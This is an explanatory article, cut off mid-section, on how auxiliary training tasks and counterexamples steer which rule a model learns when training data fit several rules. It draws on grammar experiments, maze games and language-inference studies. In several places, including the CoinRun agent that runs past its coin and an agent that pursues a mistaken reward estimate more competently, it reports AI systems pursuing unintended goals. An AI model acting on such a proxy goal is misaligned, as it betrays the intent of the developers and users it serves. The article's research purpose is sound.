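# Choosing auxiliary training tasks to steer which generalization a model adopts

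## Why training data leaves the learned rule open

An auxiliary task is an extra task or dataset that developers add to a model's training to influence how the model handles another task, called the target task. Developers usually do this to improve accuracy, but auxiliary tasks can also influence which rule the model learns. This matters because training examples usually fit more than one rule.

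A developer trains a model, typically a neural network, on many examples with correct answers. An algorithm changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the answers. Nobody writes down the rule that leads from input to answer. The model learns a rule that fits the examples, usually one of several that would.

Suppose a grocer trains a model to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, using photographs from a warehouse where every ripe tomato is red and every unripe one is green. The grocer wants the model to pick out ripe fruit, which is the intended rule. Picking out red fruit is a proxy rule. It gives the same answers as the intended rule on all of these photographs but differs elsewhere, so the photographs are ambiguous data. If the warehouse later stocks a variety that stays green when ripe, photographs of that variety form a separating test,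 a test set on which the two rules give different answers. These photographs are also out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from a situation unlike those in training.

Measuring accuracy on data held back from training does not help the grocer identify which rule the model learned, because the held-out tomatoes come from the same warehouse. Two rules that agree on every input that could turn up there have the same expected error, however many photographs the grocer adds. Rules that rarely disagree are also hard to tell apart. If they differ on one input in a thousand, a held-out set of a thousand examples has about a 37 percent chance of containing no disagreement. Otherwise, their scores will usually differ by only one or two examples, which looks like noise.

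*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. Its simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 days fits them as well as a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 days, since both give 0.3. In the paper's simulation, parameter values that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

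Large networks behave similarly. The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with identical data and settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting parameters. On ordinary held-out photographs they averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. The pixelated photographs expose differences between the copies that the ordinary test missed, though they don't reveal which rule each copy follows.

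When the training data fit both the intended rule and another one, a developer who could steer training towards the intended rule would not have to give up accuracy. A model that sorts tomatoes by ripeness, for example, loses no accuracy in the warehouse. D'Amour and colleagues contrast such underspecification with a case in which a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks carried information that the skin itself might not show, so a model that ignored them could score worse on the training data.

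### When the learned rule is a goal

In systems that act, this gap is called goal misgeneralization. The system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The standard example is an agent in the video game CoinRun that was trained to collect a coin but runs past it to the end of the level.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) formally defines goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The definition compares two explanations of the agent's recorded behaviour, τ, in the new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that behaviour if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent is executing some fixed policy with no goal behind it, averaged over policies. Goal misgeneralization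 occurs when the reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. An agent stuck in a corner also earns little reward, but its behaviour does not look goal-directed, so it falls outside the definition.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the idea to any kind of learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is still capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring out the ability. They also stress that the failure can occur even when all the feedback during training was correct. Better feedback on the same ambiguous situations would therefore not prevent it.

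### What decides between rules that fit equally well

Shah and colleagues attribute the learned rule to random effects and the model's inductive biases. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner favour some solutions over others that fit the same data.

One such bias is a preference for features that are easy to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to often learn a proxy instead of the intended goal, because proxies tend to rest on simpler features or bring reward more frequently. Redness, for example, is presumably easier to detect than ripeness. But it is hard to predict which features will be easy for a given network to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which matched the original line in colour but not shape, 89 percent of the time. Brown and Young (2026),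 in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents on images of mazes with coloured shapes, but found that shape generally influenced the agents more than colour.

A network's architecture, or layout, also affects which rule it learns. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across its whole input, while a fully connected one gives every input its own weight. According to earlier theory reviewed in *Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization* (2026), simple linear versions of the two can represent exactly the same functions and still be biased towards different ones.

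The optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into parameter changes, also affects which rule a model learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each parameter. On an artificial problem, gradient descent produced a straight boundary between two classes, while Adam produced a curved one closer to the best possible. In the paper's experiments, Adam also made models less dependent on misleading features. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that on financial data, the optimizer determined which function a model learned even when test errors were statistically indistinguishable. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should choose optimizers with such effects in mind, though it describes its own small experiments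 as closer to thought experiments.

Earlier training also has lasting effects. When Brown and Young trained agents on one goal and then another, features of the first goal continued to influence the agents after the second stage, including features that the second goal lacked.

When training data fits more than one rule, chance can determine which one a model learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first helping verb to the front gives the right question, and so does moving the main clause's helping verb. Only the main-clause rule is correct English. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first-verb rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" instead of "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" All the models scored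 100 percent on held-out sentences where the two rules agree. On a test where the rules differ, a model scores 0 if it applies the first-verb rule and 100 if it applies the main-clause rule. With some mixtures of training data, some runs that differed only in their random seed ended near 0 and others near 100, while still others never settled on either rule.

Random seeds also matter when finetuning pretrained language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that, after finetuning on the same instructions, some cognitive biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Averages over seeds were more stable. A single training run is therefore weak evidence of what models learn from a dataset.

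### Adding a second task

The direct way to fix ambiguous data is to add examples where the rules lead to different labels, such as crates of correctly labeled ripe green tomatoes in the grocer's case. This requires the developer to have thought of the proxy and to have such examples, and often neither is true. The developer can still add other training data, whereas changing the architecture is rarely an option for a large model that already exists, and nobody can tell in advance which random seed will produce the intended rule.

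In the simplest arrangement, the model trains on both tasks at once and the algorithm minimises a joint loss:

L = L_target + λ L_auxiliary

A loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are. L_target is the average loss on the target task's examples, L_auxiliary is the average loss on the auxiliary task's examples, and L is the total. The weight λ (lambda), zero or greater, sets how much the auxiliary task counts. At λ = 0 the auxiliary task has no influence, and at λ = 1 the two losses count equally.

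On ambiguous data, a model with the intended rule and a model with the proxy rule have the same L_target. Subtract one total from the other and that term cancels:

L(intended) − L(proxy) = λ [L_auxiliary(intended) − L_auxiliary(proxy)]

Only the auxiliary task can now break the tie. If the auxiliary loss is lower with the intended rule, the bracket is negative and the joint loss is lower with that rule too. Suppose the grocer's model must also estimate from each photograph how firm the tomato is. Colour alone will not distinguish a firm red tomato from a soft one, so the network needs another feature, perhaps skin texture, which it could also use to judge ripeness.

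A network with spare capacity could also detect texture for the firmness task and still sort by colour for the ripeness task. Both rules then have the same auxiliary loss, so the bracket is zero and the two rules remain tied. The equation also compares only finished models, and training may never reach the one with the lowest total.

Auxiliary data can be introduced before, alongside or after the target task. The joint loss only describes training on both together. When they are trained separately, each stage has its own loss and starts from the previous stage's parameters. Today's large language models are trained in stages like this, starting with pretraining on a large body of general text, followed by fine-tuning on example responses and then reinforcement learning. Some developers add a midtraining stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. An auxiliary task trained before the target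 task can shape the features available to it, while one trained afterwards can alter or overwrite a rule the model has already learned.

### Where the idea comes from

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) is the classic account of training on several tasks together. Caruana trained small networks to steer a simulated vehicle from a one-line image of the road. Some networks also predicted eight other quantities, such as the positions of the road's centre line and edges. Their steering error was about 16 percent lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone. To check that the content of the extra tasks was responsible, he randomly shuffled their answers among the training examples, and the benefit disappeared.

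In another experiment, he constructed two tasks, each with two possible solutions. The first task could end in solution A or B, the second in A or C, and networks trained on either task alone reached its two solutions equally often. Networks trained on both usually ended in A, the solution the tasks shared. He then changed the first task so that it always led to B. Adding the second task did not change this, and the second task now usually ended in C. So an auxiliary task can determine the solution when the target task leaves the choice open, but may fail if the target task already strongly favors a different one. It can also push the target task away from a solution they might have shared.

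*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) gives a mathematical version of this idea. In Baxter's model, a learner sees related tasks drawn at random from an environment and searches for one restricted set of candidate solutions that contains a good solution to each task it has seen. Seeing more tasks rules out more sets. For neural networks that share features across tasks, the number of examples needed per task grows at most in proportion to a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks, a reflects how many examples one task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures how complex the possible features are. If a were 100 and b were 10,000, a single task would need on the order of 10,100 examples, and each of a hundred tasks would need about 200.

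The idea that related tasks narrow the range of acceptable solutions comes from Baxter's work, which does not show that the intended rule is among those that remain. Baxter's guarantee covers new tasks from the same environment, with error measured on each task's own kind of data. The intended and proxy rules are assumed to do equally well on that data, so both can remain.

### Better performance or a different rule

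A developer may add an auxiliary task to improve the model's performance on the target task or to change the rule the model uses to solve it. Caruana's steering result concerns performance. He also suggested that learning to find lane markings would make a network attend to markings it would otherwise ignore, which is a claim about the rule. But lower steering error doesn't establish that the network steers by the markings. Establishing that requires a test that separates the possible rules, such as a road whose markings and edges point in different directions.

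Either aim can succeed without the other. The grocer's model could become better at recognising red in poor light and still reject every ripe green tomato. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, models with opposite rules scored perfectly on held-out data. Greater ability can even make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using a faulty estimate of what is rewarding. If its predictions of the world improve, it will pursue the wrong goal more competently.

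It is not yet known whether developers can steer which rule a model learns by choosing auxiliary data, or whether they can tell before training that a choice will work. Caruana doubted that any theory would ever reliably predict which tasks help or hurt one another, and he was writing about performance, which developers can at least measure on held-out data. They can detect a change of rule only with a test on which the intended rule and the proxy give different answers, and to build that test they must already suspect what the proxy is.

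## How a second task changes the rule learned for the first

An auxiliary task can change the rule a model learns for the target task, even if no auxiliary example shows which rule is right. One way it can do this is by making the model represent a feature more strongly, since the model will then tend to rely on that feature in the target task too.

### A toy model

The following model is only an illustration, with convenient numbers. Suppose the grocer's network has two parts: an encoder that extracts features from a photograph, and an output layer that combines them into an answer. There are just two features. Skin texture, x₁, supports the intended rule, and colour, x₂, supports the proxy rule. Each equals +1 if it points to a ripe tomato and −1 if it points to an unripe one. The encoder multiplies texture by g₁ and colour by g₂, and the output layer applies the weights w₁ and w₂:

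output = w₁g₁x₁ + w₂g₂x₂

A positive output means "ripe". In the warehouse the two features always agree, so the network fits every photograph exactly if w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. Suppose training holds the encoder fixed and finds the pair with the smallest w₁² + w₂². (Gradient descent finds that pair if both weights start at zero, because each step changes them in proportion to g₁ and g₂.) Then w₁ = g₁/(g₁² + g₂²), and texture's share of the output is:

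w₁g₁ = g₁²/(g₁² + g₂²)

The g's appear squared because a feature that the encoder scales up also gets a larger weight.

Colour is probably easier to detect than texture, so let g₁ be 1 and g₂ be 2. Texture then has a 20 percent share. For a ripe green tomato, x₁ is +1 and x₂ is −1, so the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the network rejects it. If the grocer first trains the encoder to estimate firmness, and this raises g₁ to 4, texture's share rises to 80 percent. The output becomes +0.6, and the network accepts the tomato. Other auxiliary tasks would have other effects:

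| What the auxiliary task uses | g₁ (texture) | g₂ (colour) | Texture's share | Output for a ripe green tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary task | 1 | 2 | 20% | −0.60 (unripe) |
| Texture, heavily | 4 | 2 | 80% | +0.60 (ripe) |
| Texture, slightly | 1.5 | 2 | 36% | −0.28 (unripe) |
| Colour | 1 | 4 | 6% | −0.88 (unripe) |
| Both equally | 4 | 8 | 20% | −0.60 (unripe) |

All five networks classify every warehouse photograph correctly, and both rules still have the same joint loss. The auxiliary task matters because it makes one feature easier to use. An auxiliary task that uses the right feature can still fail. If it uses texture only slightly, texture's share rises, but the answer flips only once g₁ exceeds g₂. A task that strengthens both features equally has no effect.

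In most real training, the encoder keeps changing while the output layer learns. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) derives a penalty that training keeps small in simple networks where both layers learn. Let β be how heavily the target task relies on a feature and β_aux how heavily the auxiliary task relied on it. For features that the auxiliary task made large, the penalty is about β²/|β_aux|, so doubling β_aux halves it. The toy model's penalty has the same form, β²/g². For features that the auxiliary task did not use, the penalty grows in proportion to |β|. Networks can therefore still learn new features, but tend to learn few.

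In their simulations, networks trained on both tasks made smaller errors on the target task than networks trained on it alone, if the tasks shared features. When the tasks shared only some features, the networks reused those and learned the others. Features that were similar but not shared also helped if the networks trained on the auxiliary task first. When they trained on both tasks at once, similar features helped only if target examples were scarce, because the networks encoded those features in separate units. But the simulations all measured ordinary test error, and none tested whether a network learned an intended rule or a proxy.

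### Turning statements into questions

Grammar experiments test which of two rules a model learns for turning statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's helping verb to the front, and is called hierarchical because it depends on how clauses nest inside one another. The linear rule moves whichever helping verb comes first in the statement. Children rarely follow the linear rule, although they seldom hear sentences that would show it to be wrong. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded from this that people must have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules, as Yedetore and Kim (2024) recount in *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*.

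Neural networks have no such bias built in, and early results suggested that they needed one. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) found that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, strongly tended to learn the linear rule. Researchers still use the problem to compare architectures, as in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025).

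The standard training set contains two tasks: turning a statement into a question (the target task) and repeating the statement (the auxiliary task). A marker after each statement indicates which task to do. The question examples must be ambiguous, so they include sentences like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", where the first helping verb is also the main one. This sentence is right-branching, meaning that the extra clause comes at the end. The copying examples can also include center-embedded sentences, where a clause interrupts the main clause, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", because a copied sentence does not reveal which verb a question would move.

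Qin and colleagues tested what the copying data contribute by training small transformers from scratch on the questions alone, the questions plus center-embedded sentences to copy, or the questions plus right-branching sentences to copy. They used the same 50 random seeds for each training set. All of the models passed the ordinary held-out test. Most of the models that copied center-embedded sentences learned the hierarchical rule, but none of the others did.

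The question examples were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the auxiliary data. The right-branching set is a good control because it adds the same copying task without the interrupted clauses. Extra text and practice at copying were evidently not enough to produce the difference.

The right-branching models did not learn the linear rule either. In a further experiment with 50,000 questions and 50,000 sentences to copy, models with only right-branching copies scored about 25 percent on the separating test, roughly the score expected from guessing. When 1 percent of the copies were center-embedded, the models consistently scored 0, the linear rule's score. A small amount of the helpful data therefore produced the linear proxy rule more reliably than none. When nearly all the copies were center-embedded, making 1 percent right-branching sharply reduced how often models generalized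 hierarchically.

### Why copying affects question formation

The copying task can teach grammar, even though copying itself does not seem to require any, because these models train to predict every word in an example, including the statement that they will later copy. Take the sentence "The unicorns who do admire the dog don't sleep." After "dog", the model has to predict a plural helping verb to agree with "unicorns", although the nearest noun is singular. Predicting that verb well requires keeping track of the main clause across the relative clause that interrupts it. In a right-branching sentence, the main verb comes right after its subject, so predicting from neighbouring words is enough.

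If this explanation is right, the effect should depend on which words count towards the loss. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on the same kind of data. Models trained to predict every word chose the hierarchical option about 75 percent of the time on average across five seeds, and some reached 100 percent. No model trained with the other four objectives at standard settings reached 100 percent on question formation. One of these was the sequence-to-sequence objective, which counts only the output words. Petty and Frank used it, which probably explains why their transformers looked so strongly linear.

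A model can still learn the hierarchical rule without predicting the statement. When Ahuja and colleagues trained a 12-layer model to predict only the output, word by word, it learned the rule perfectly in three of five seeds.

Yedetore and Kim tested the role of subject-verb agreement by removing all plurals from the data. The questions remained as ambiguous as before, but helping verbs no longer carried information about their subjects. Eight of ten models then followed the linear rule completely, and the other two chose the hierarchical option 43 and 67 percent of the time. Much of the benefit of copying therefore seems to come from agreement.

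Several further experiments each added a different auxiliary task to copying and question formation. In one, the model translated each statement into a logical formula that expressed its meaning. With a sequence-to-sequence objective and fairly short training, this raised the share of hierarchical choices from 5 to 60 percent. The table shows the results of longer training.

| Added auxiliary task | Model predicts every word | Model predicts only the output |
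|---|---|---|
| None | Hierarchical on average, but late and with wide variation between seeds | Mostly linear |
| Translate the statement into a formula | Hierarchical early, little variation | Mostly hierarchical, early |
| Copy the formula | No gain | No gain |
| Mark the main helping verb | Hierarchical early, little variation | Linear |
| Mark the main verb | Often hierarchical, wide variation | Linear |
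| Bracket all the phrases | Often hierarchical, wide variation | Linear |

Bracketing all the phrases gave no reliable benefit, even though it spells out the sentence's entire structure. Marking the main helping verb did help reliably, while marking the main verb, often the very next word, did not. General relatedness to the target task is a poor guide to whether an auxiliary task will help. The auxiliary task seems to need to draw the particular distinction that the target data leave open, here between the main helping verb and the first one. In the toy model's terms, it has to raise g₁.

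This cannot be the full explanation, because marking the main helping verb did not help models that predicted only the output, while translation into formulas did. One possible reason is that a negation in the main clause appears at the front of the formula, much as the helping verb appears at the front of the question. Yedetore and Kim tested this by using tense instead of negation and putting the relevant symbol at the end of the formula, and the benefit remained.

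### When the intended rule is simpler

Ahuja and colleagues offer a more general explanation. A model trained to predict every word needs an account of whole sentences, and the hierarchical rule may belong to the simplest such account even if the linear rule is simpler for questions alone. To measure this, they wrote small grammars, sets of rules that generate sentences, and compared them with Bayes' theorem:

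log p(G | D) = log p(G) + log p(D | G) + constant

For a grammar G and data D, p(G) is higher when the grammar has fewer symbols and rules, and p(D | G) is higher when the grammar fits the data better. The comparison used an easier task, in which the model completes a sentence with a singular or plural verb.

On a varied dataset with 120 types of sentence, the hierarchical grammar had a better total score than the linear grammar, −1,006 against −1,235. The linear grammar fitted slightly better (−616 against −639), but it needed 63 rules instead of 38 and so scored worse for simplicity (−619 against −367). On a dataset with 12 types, a crude grammar that allowed any kind of word to follow any other beat both, with −172 against −203 and −220. Consistent with these scores, transformers generalized hierarchically after training on the varied data but showed no preference after training on the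 less varied data.

On this view, auxiliary data can favour the intended rule by adding examples that the proxy explains poorly. The evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from one task, two datasets and a few handwritten grammars. Changing the weight of the comparison's complexity penalty did not alter the result. Qin and colleagues object that the account does not explain why models usually learn the linear rule first, or why models trained on identical data with different seeds learn different rules.

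### How varied the auxiliary data must be

Qin and colleagues also varied the number of sentence structures in the copying data while keeping the number of sentences fixed. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" count as one structure because they differ only in vocabulary. All the copied sentences were center-embedded, so the data favoured the hierarchical rule.

With fewer than five structures, training was stable but models did not learn a general rule. Models trained to copy sentences with a single structure formed questions correctly from statements with that structure or a similar one, and guessed on the rest. With 5 to 20 structures, results on the separating test fluctuated widely during training. With at least 50, models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

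Variety made models more likely to apply some rule consistently, but the mixture of sentences influenced which one. In another experiment, 99 percent of the copies were right-branching, and Qin and colleagues varied only the structures in the remaining 1 percent. The same pattern appeared, except that with enough variety the models settled on the linear rule rather than the intended one. A developer who makes auxiliary data more varied without checking the mixture could therefore end up with a model that applies an unintended rule more consistently.

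### Tense inflection

Qin and colleagues ran similar tests on tense inflection, in which a model puts past-tense sentences into the present. "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" should become "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles". The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, "zebra". The linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun, "peacocks", and produces "smile". If the sentence had "peacock" instead of "peacocks", both rules would give the right answer.

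In this task, center-embedded sentences fit both rules when the subject and the distracting noun are both singular or both plural, so they can go into the task's training data without a separate copying task. Qin and colleagues varied the share of center-embedded sentences from 5 to 95 percent. At 5 percent, most models did worse than chance on right-branching sentences where the rules give different answers, and about as well as chance on center-embedded ones. As the share rose to 50 percent, models from most random seeds succeeded on both kinds. Adding a task of copying past-tense sentences made no difference.

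So the center-embedded sentences were what mattered in both cases, and an auxiliary task was only one way to supply them. A developer who can add similarly informative examples to the target task while keeping it ambiguous may not need a separate task.

However, the type of sentence mattered for only one of the two tasks. Sentences like "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", where the keys are also the subject of the inner clause, had a stronger effect on tense inflection than sentences like "The keys that the bear uses are on the table", where the keys are the object of that clause. Both kinds worked equally well for question formation. The best auxiliary data for one target task may not be the best for another, even when the intended rules are closely related.

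### Same data, different rule

Auxiliary data usually changed the odds that a model would learn the hierarchical rule, but did not guarantee it. To see why runs differed, Qin and colleagues measured accuracy on the separating test every 2,000 training steps and averaged the absolute change between consecutive measurements. For example, a run that scored 0, 60, 20 and 80 percent would average about 53 points of change. Runs with little change always ended close to 0 or 100 percent, while runs with large changes could end at any accuracy. Mixing substantial amounts of both kinds of copying data produced more of these unstable runs, yet accuracy on ordinary held-out questions stayed stable in all of them.

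The result also depends on when the models are tested. On the original question-formation data, all models scored 0 on the separating test when their training loss levelled off. Many of them moved towards the hierarchical rule only later, a delayed change known as structural grokking. A developer who stopped training when the loss levelled off would have concluded that the auxiliary data had failed.

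Testing a model soon after adding a new task can also mislead. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers to continue number sequences that followed one of two unstated rules, with some numbers hidden. Adding the second rule initially reduced accuracy on the first, but accuracy recovered with further training, and the model passed 98 percent. Training on both rules from the start did not succeed within 1,200 passes through the data. The experiment measured ability rather than which generalization the model adopted, since neither rule was a proxy for the other.

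One model can also contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained model that chose the hierarchical option 30 percent of the time and switched off selected attention heads, the components that move information between words. Switching off one set of heads left a model that always followed the hierarchical rule, and switching off another set left one that always followed the linear rule. The same procedure failed on randomly initialised networks, so it was probably not creating the rules itself. Both versions could be recovered for most of training, even as the full model became more hierarchical. A model that scores well on the separating test may therefore still contain the proxy rule.

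Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked more closely at the split between seeds by training 80 models for each mixture of copying data. When 10 percent of the copies were center-embedded, mean accuracy on the separating test jumped from near 0 to about 80 percent. But the models fell into two groups, with some scoring 0 and others between 80 and 100 percent. Even when all of the copies were center-embedded, some models followed the linear rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may reflect too little variety in the data.

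The split persisted in larger models. With 90 percent center-embedded copies, three-layer models clustered around 70 percent, and few applied either rule consistently. Most six-layer models reached 100 percent, but some scored 0. The extra layers made models apply the rule they had learned more consistently, even when it was the wrong one.

It therefore makes more sense to ask how often auxiliary data lead to the intended rule than whether they do. A few runs give only a rough estimate. If a training set produced the intended rule in 80 percent of runs, five runs would all succeed about a third of the time, so a developer could easily miss the failures.

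Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found similar groups in another task. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data: checking that the parentheses nested properly, or checking that there were equal numbers of opening and closing ones. All the models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on held-out data. On a test where the two rules gave different answers, most models formed groups around these rules, but a third group judged each string by its first symbol. These models did not use that heuristic on the ordinary data, where it would have failed. So a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs need not match either rule the developer had in mind.

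The number of layers and the strength of weight decay, which keeps parameters small, also affected the result. No single-layer model learned the nesting rule. Stronger weight decay favoured nesting in two-layer models but counting in models with one or three layers. Auxiliary data that work for one model may therefore need retesting if its architecture or training settings change.

### What small models cannot show

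These experiments are unusually clean because the researchers knew both candidate rules in advance, could keep the target data perfectly ambiguous, and had thousands of test examples that distinguished the two rules. By contrast, a developer who wants a model to be honest has no exact definition of honesty and no complete list of proxies for it. Qin and colleagues used a vocabulary of 72 items, and in their main mixtures the auxiliary data made up half of the training set. They warn that their findings may not carry over to larger models or to training on many tasks.

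Correct behaviour also doesn't reveal how a model produces it. Yedetore and Kim point out that a model could form questions hierarchically by using a shortcut, without representing clauses. Such a model might fail on another kind of sentence.

These models also started from random parameters, whereas developers usually begin with a pretrained model. *How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) builds on earlier findings that pretraining can teach models to rely on hierarchical features in later tasks. In the toy model, this is like starting with a large g₁, so an auxiliary task might add little. If pretraining had strengthened the proxy instead, the same task might be too weak to change anything. We cannot tell from the small grammar models which case is more common. Prior training clearly can matter in larger models, where identical fine-tuning has led to different values when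 the models were first trained on different documents.

It is also unclear how much random seeds matter at larger scales. Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train many large models from scratch, so they repeatedly reset the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, and trained on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 10 percent multiple-choice data, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into two groups, one that hardly ever gave a valid answer and one that did at least as well as guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently performed around chance or better. These results concern whether a model learns an ability, not which of two rules it adopts when both fit the data. Li and colleagues expect scale to reduce random variation without eliminating it, but a developer who can afford only one large training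 run cannot directly measure what remains.

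## Examples in which the proxy and the intended rule disagree

The most direct remedy for ambiguous data is to add counterexamples, meaning target examples on which the proxy gives the wrong answer, such as the grocer's ripe green tomatoes. Suppose they make up a share α of the target data, and the proxy rule's loss on each exceeds the intended rule's by c. The comparison of joint losses then gains a term:

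L(intended) − L(proxy) = −αc + λ [L_auxiliary(intended) − L_auxiliary(proxy)]

Either term can break the tie between the proxy and the intended rule. Correctly labeled counterexamples always push the model towards the intended rule, but the push is weak when α is small. It is less clear whether auxiliary data can do the same when the target data contain no counterexamples.

### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Going right therefore earned as much as going for the coin, so the agent could end up running past coins placed elsewhere.

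They then trained more agents, varying the share of training levels with randomly placed coins. When about 2,000 of 100,000 levels (2 percent) had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced misses further.

An agent running right will hit some coins by accident, so the number of coins collected is a misleading measure. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by working out how often an agent would run into a coin it could not see. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The standard agent still ran past coins, so its small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

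One kind of counterexample can rule out several proxies. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent had learned to reach the wall or to go right. It ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which suggests it had learned to go right. But neither proxy reliably leads to a randomly placed coin, so a developer could have fixed the problem with such coins without knowing which proxy the agent had learned.

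Counterexamples do not always need to cover every case. When Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of the level in CoinRun, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. This result may be specific to CoinRun. In a maze where the reward was cheese near one corner, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region where it could appear was quite large.

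### How many counterexamples are enough

Langosco and colleagues tested no share of counterexamples between 0 and 2 percent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested shares from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 in three maze games. Cheese usually lay in the corner in one game and on a dish in another, and in the third the agent had to collect keys to open chests. Standard training needed counterexamples in about 1 percent of levels for the dish game and about 10 percent for the other two, so 2 percent is not a general threshold.

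The paper also proves that a few counterexamples may not be enough to rule out the proxy. Suppose the reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, counterexamples make up a share α of the levels, and training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible. An agent that always follows the proxy loses nothing on ambiguous levels and at most 1 on each counterexample, so it loses at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop while the agent still follows the proxy. For example, if ε were 0.05, a 2 percent share of counterexamples would not rule out the proxy. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and an agent may still learn the intended goal.

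One remedy is to replay levels on which the agent has high regret, which is the best reward available on a level minus the reward the agent obtained. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so this raises the share of counterexamples without anyone having to identify the proxy. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1 percent of the generated levels were counterexamples. The most advanced version, using exact regrets, worked in all three games even at 1 in 100,000. But when that version had to estimate regrets in the keys game, it did worse than standard training. The method also needs the reward to be correct on counterexamples, and it needs counterexamples to appear occasionally or an editing step that can create them.

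The number of counterexamples needed also depends on what a model has learned before. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on 20 ambiguous tasks. In one, the intended rule was to pick out sentences whose main verb ends in "-ing", but in the training data those were also the sentences in which "the" came before "a". The team then replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the training data with counterexamples.

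| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the intended rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was never complete |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3 and 1 percent |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1 and 0.3 percent |
| About 30 billion | Sometimes none |

Most of the models with little pretraining could already detect the linguistic features when no other features fit the training data, but they did not favor them when others fit too. Teaching a model to detect the right feature through an auxiliary task may therefore not be enough to change the rule it uses.

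### Sentences that share the same words

In tasks that compare two sentences, a model can learn to rely on word overlap. In natural language inference, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, and it usually does if the first contains all of its words. For example, "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" implies "The doctor mentioned the manager". But "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists", even though all the words of the second sentence appear in the first.

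In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied whether auxiliary tasks reduce reliance on this shortcut. They used BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by current standards (BERT's base version has 110 million parameters). The target tasks were inference, with 393,000 training pairs from the MNLI dataset, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, with 364,000 pairs from Quora Question Pairs (QQP).

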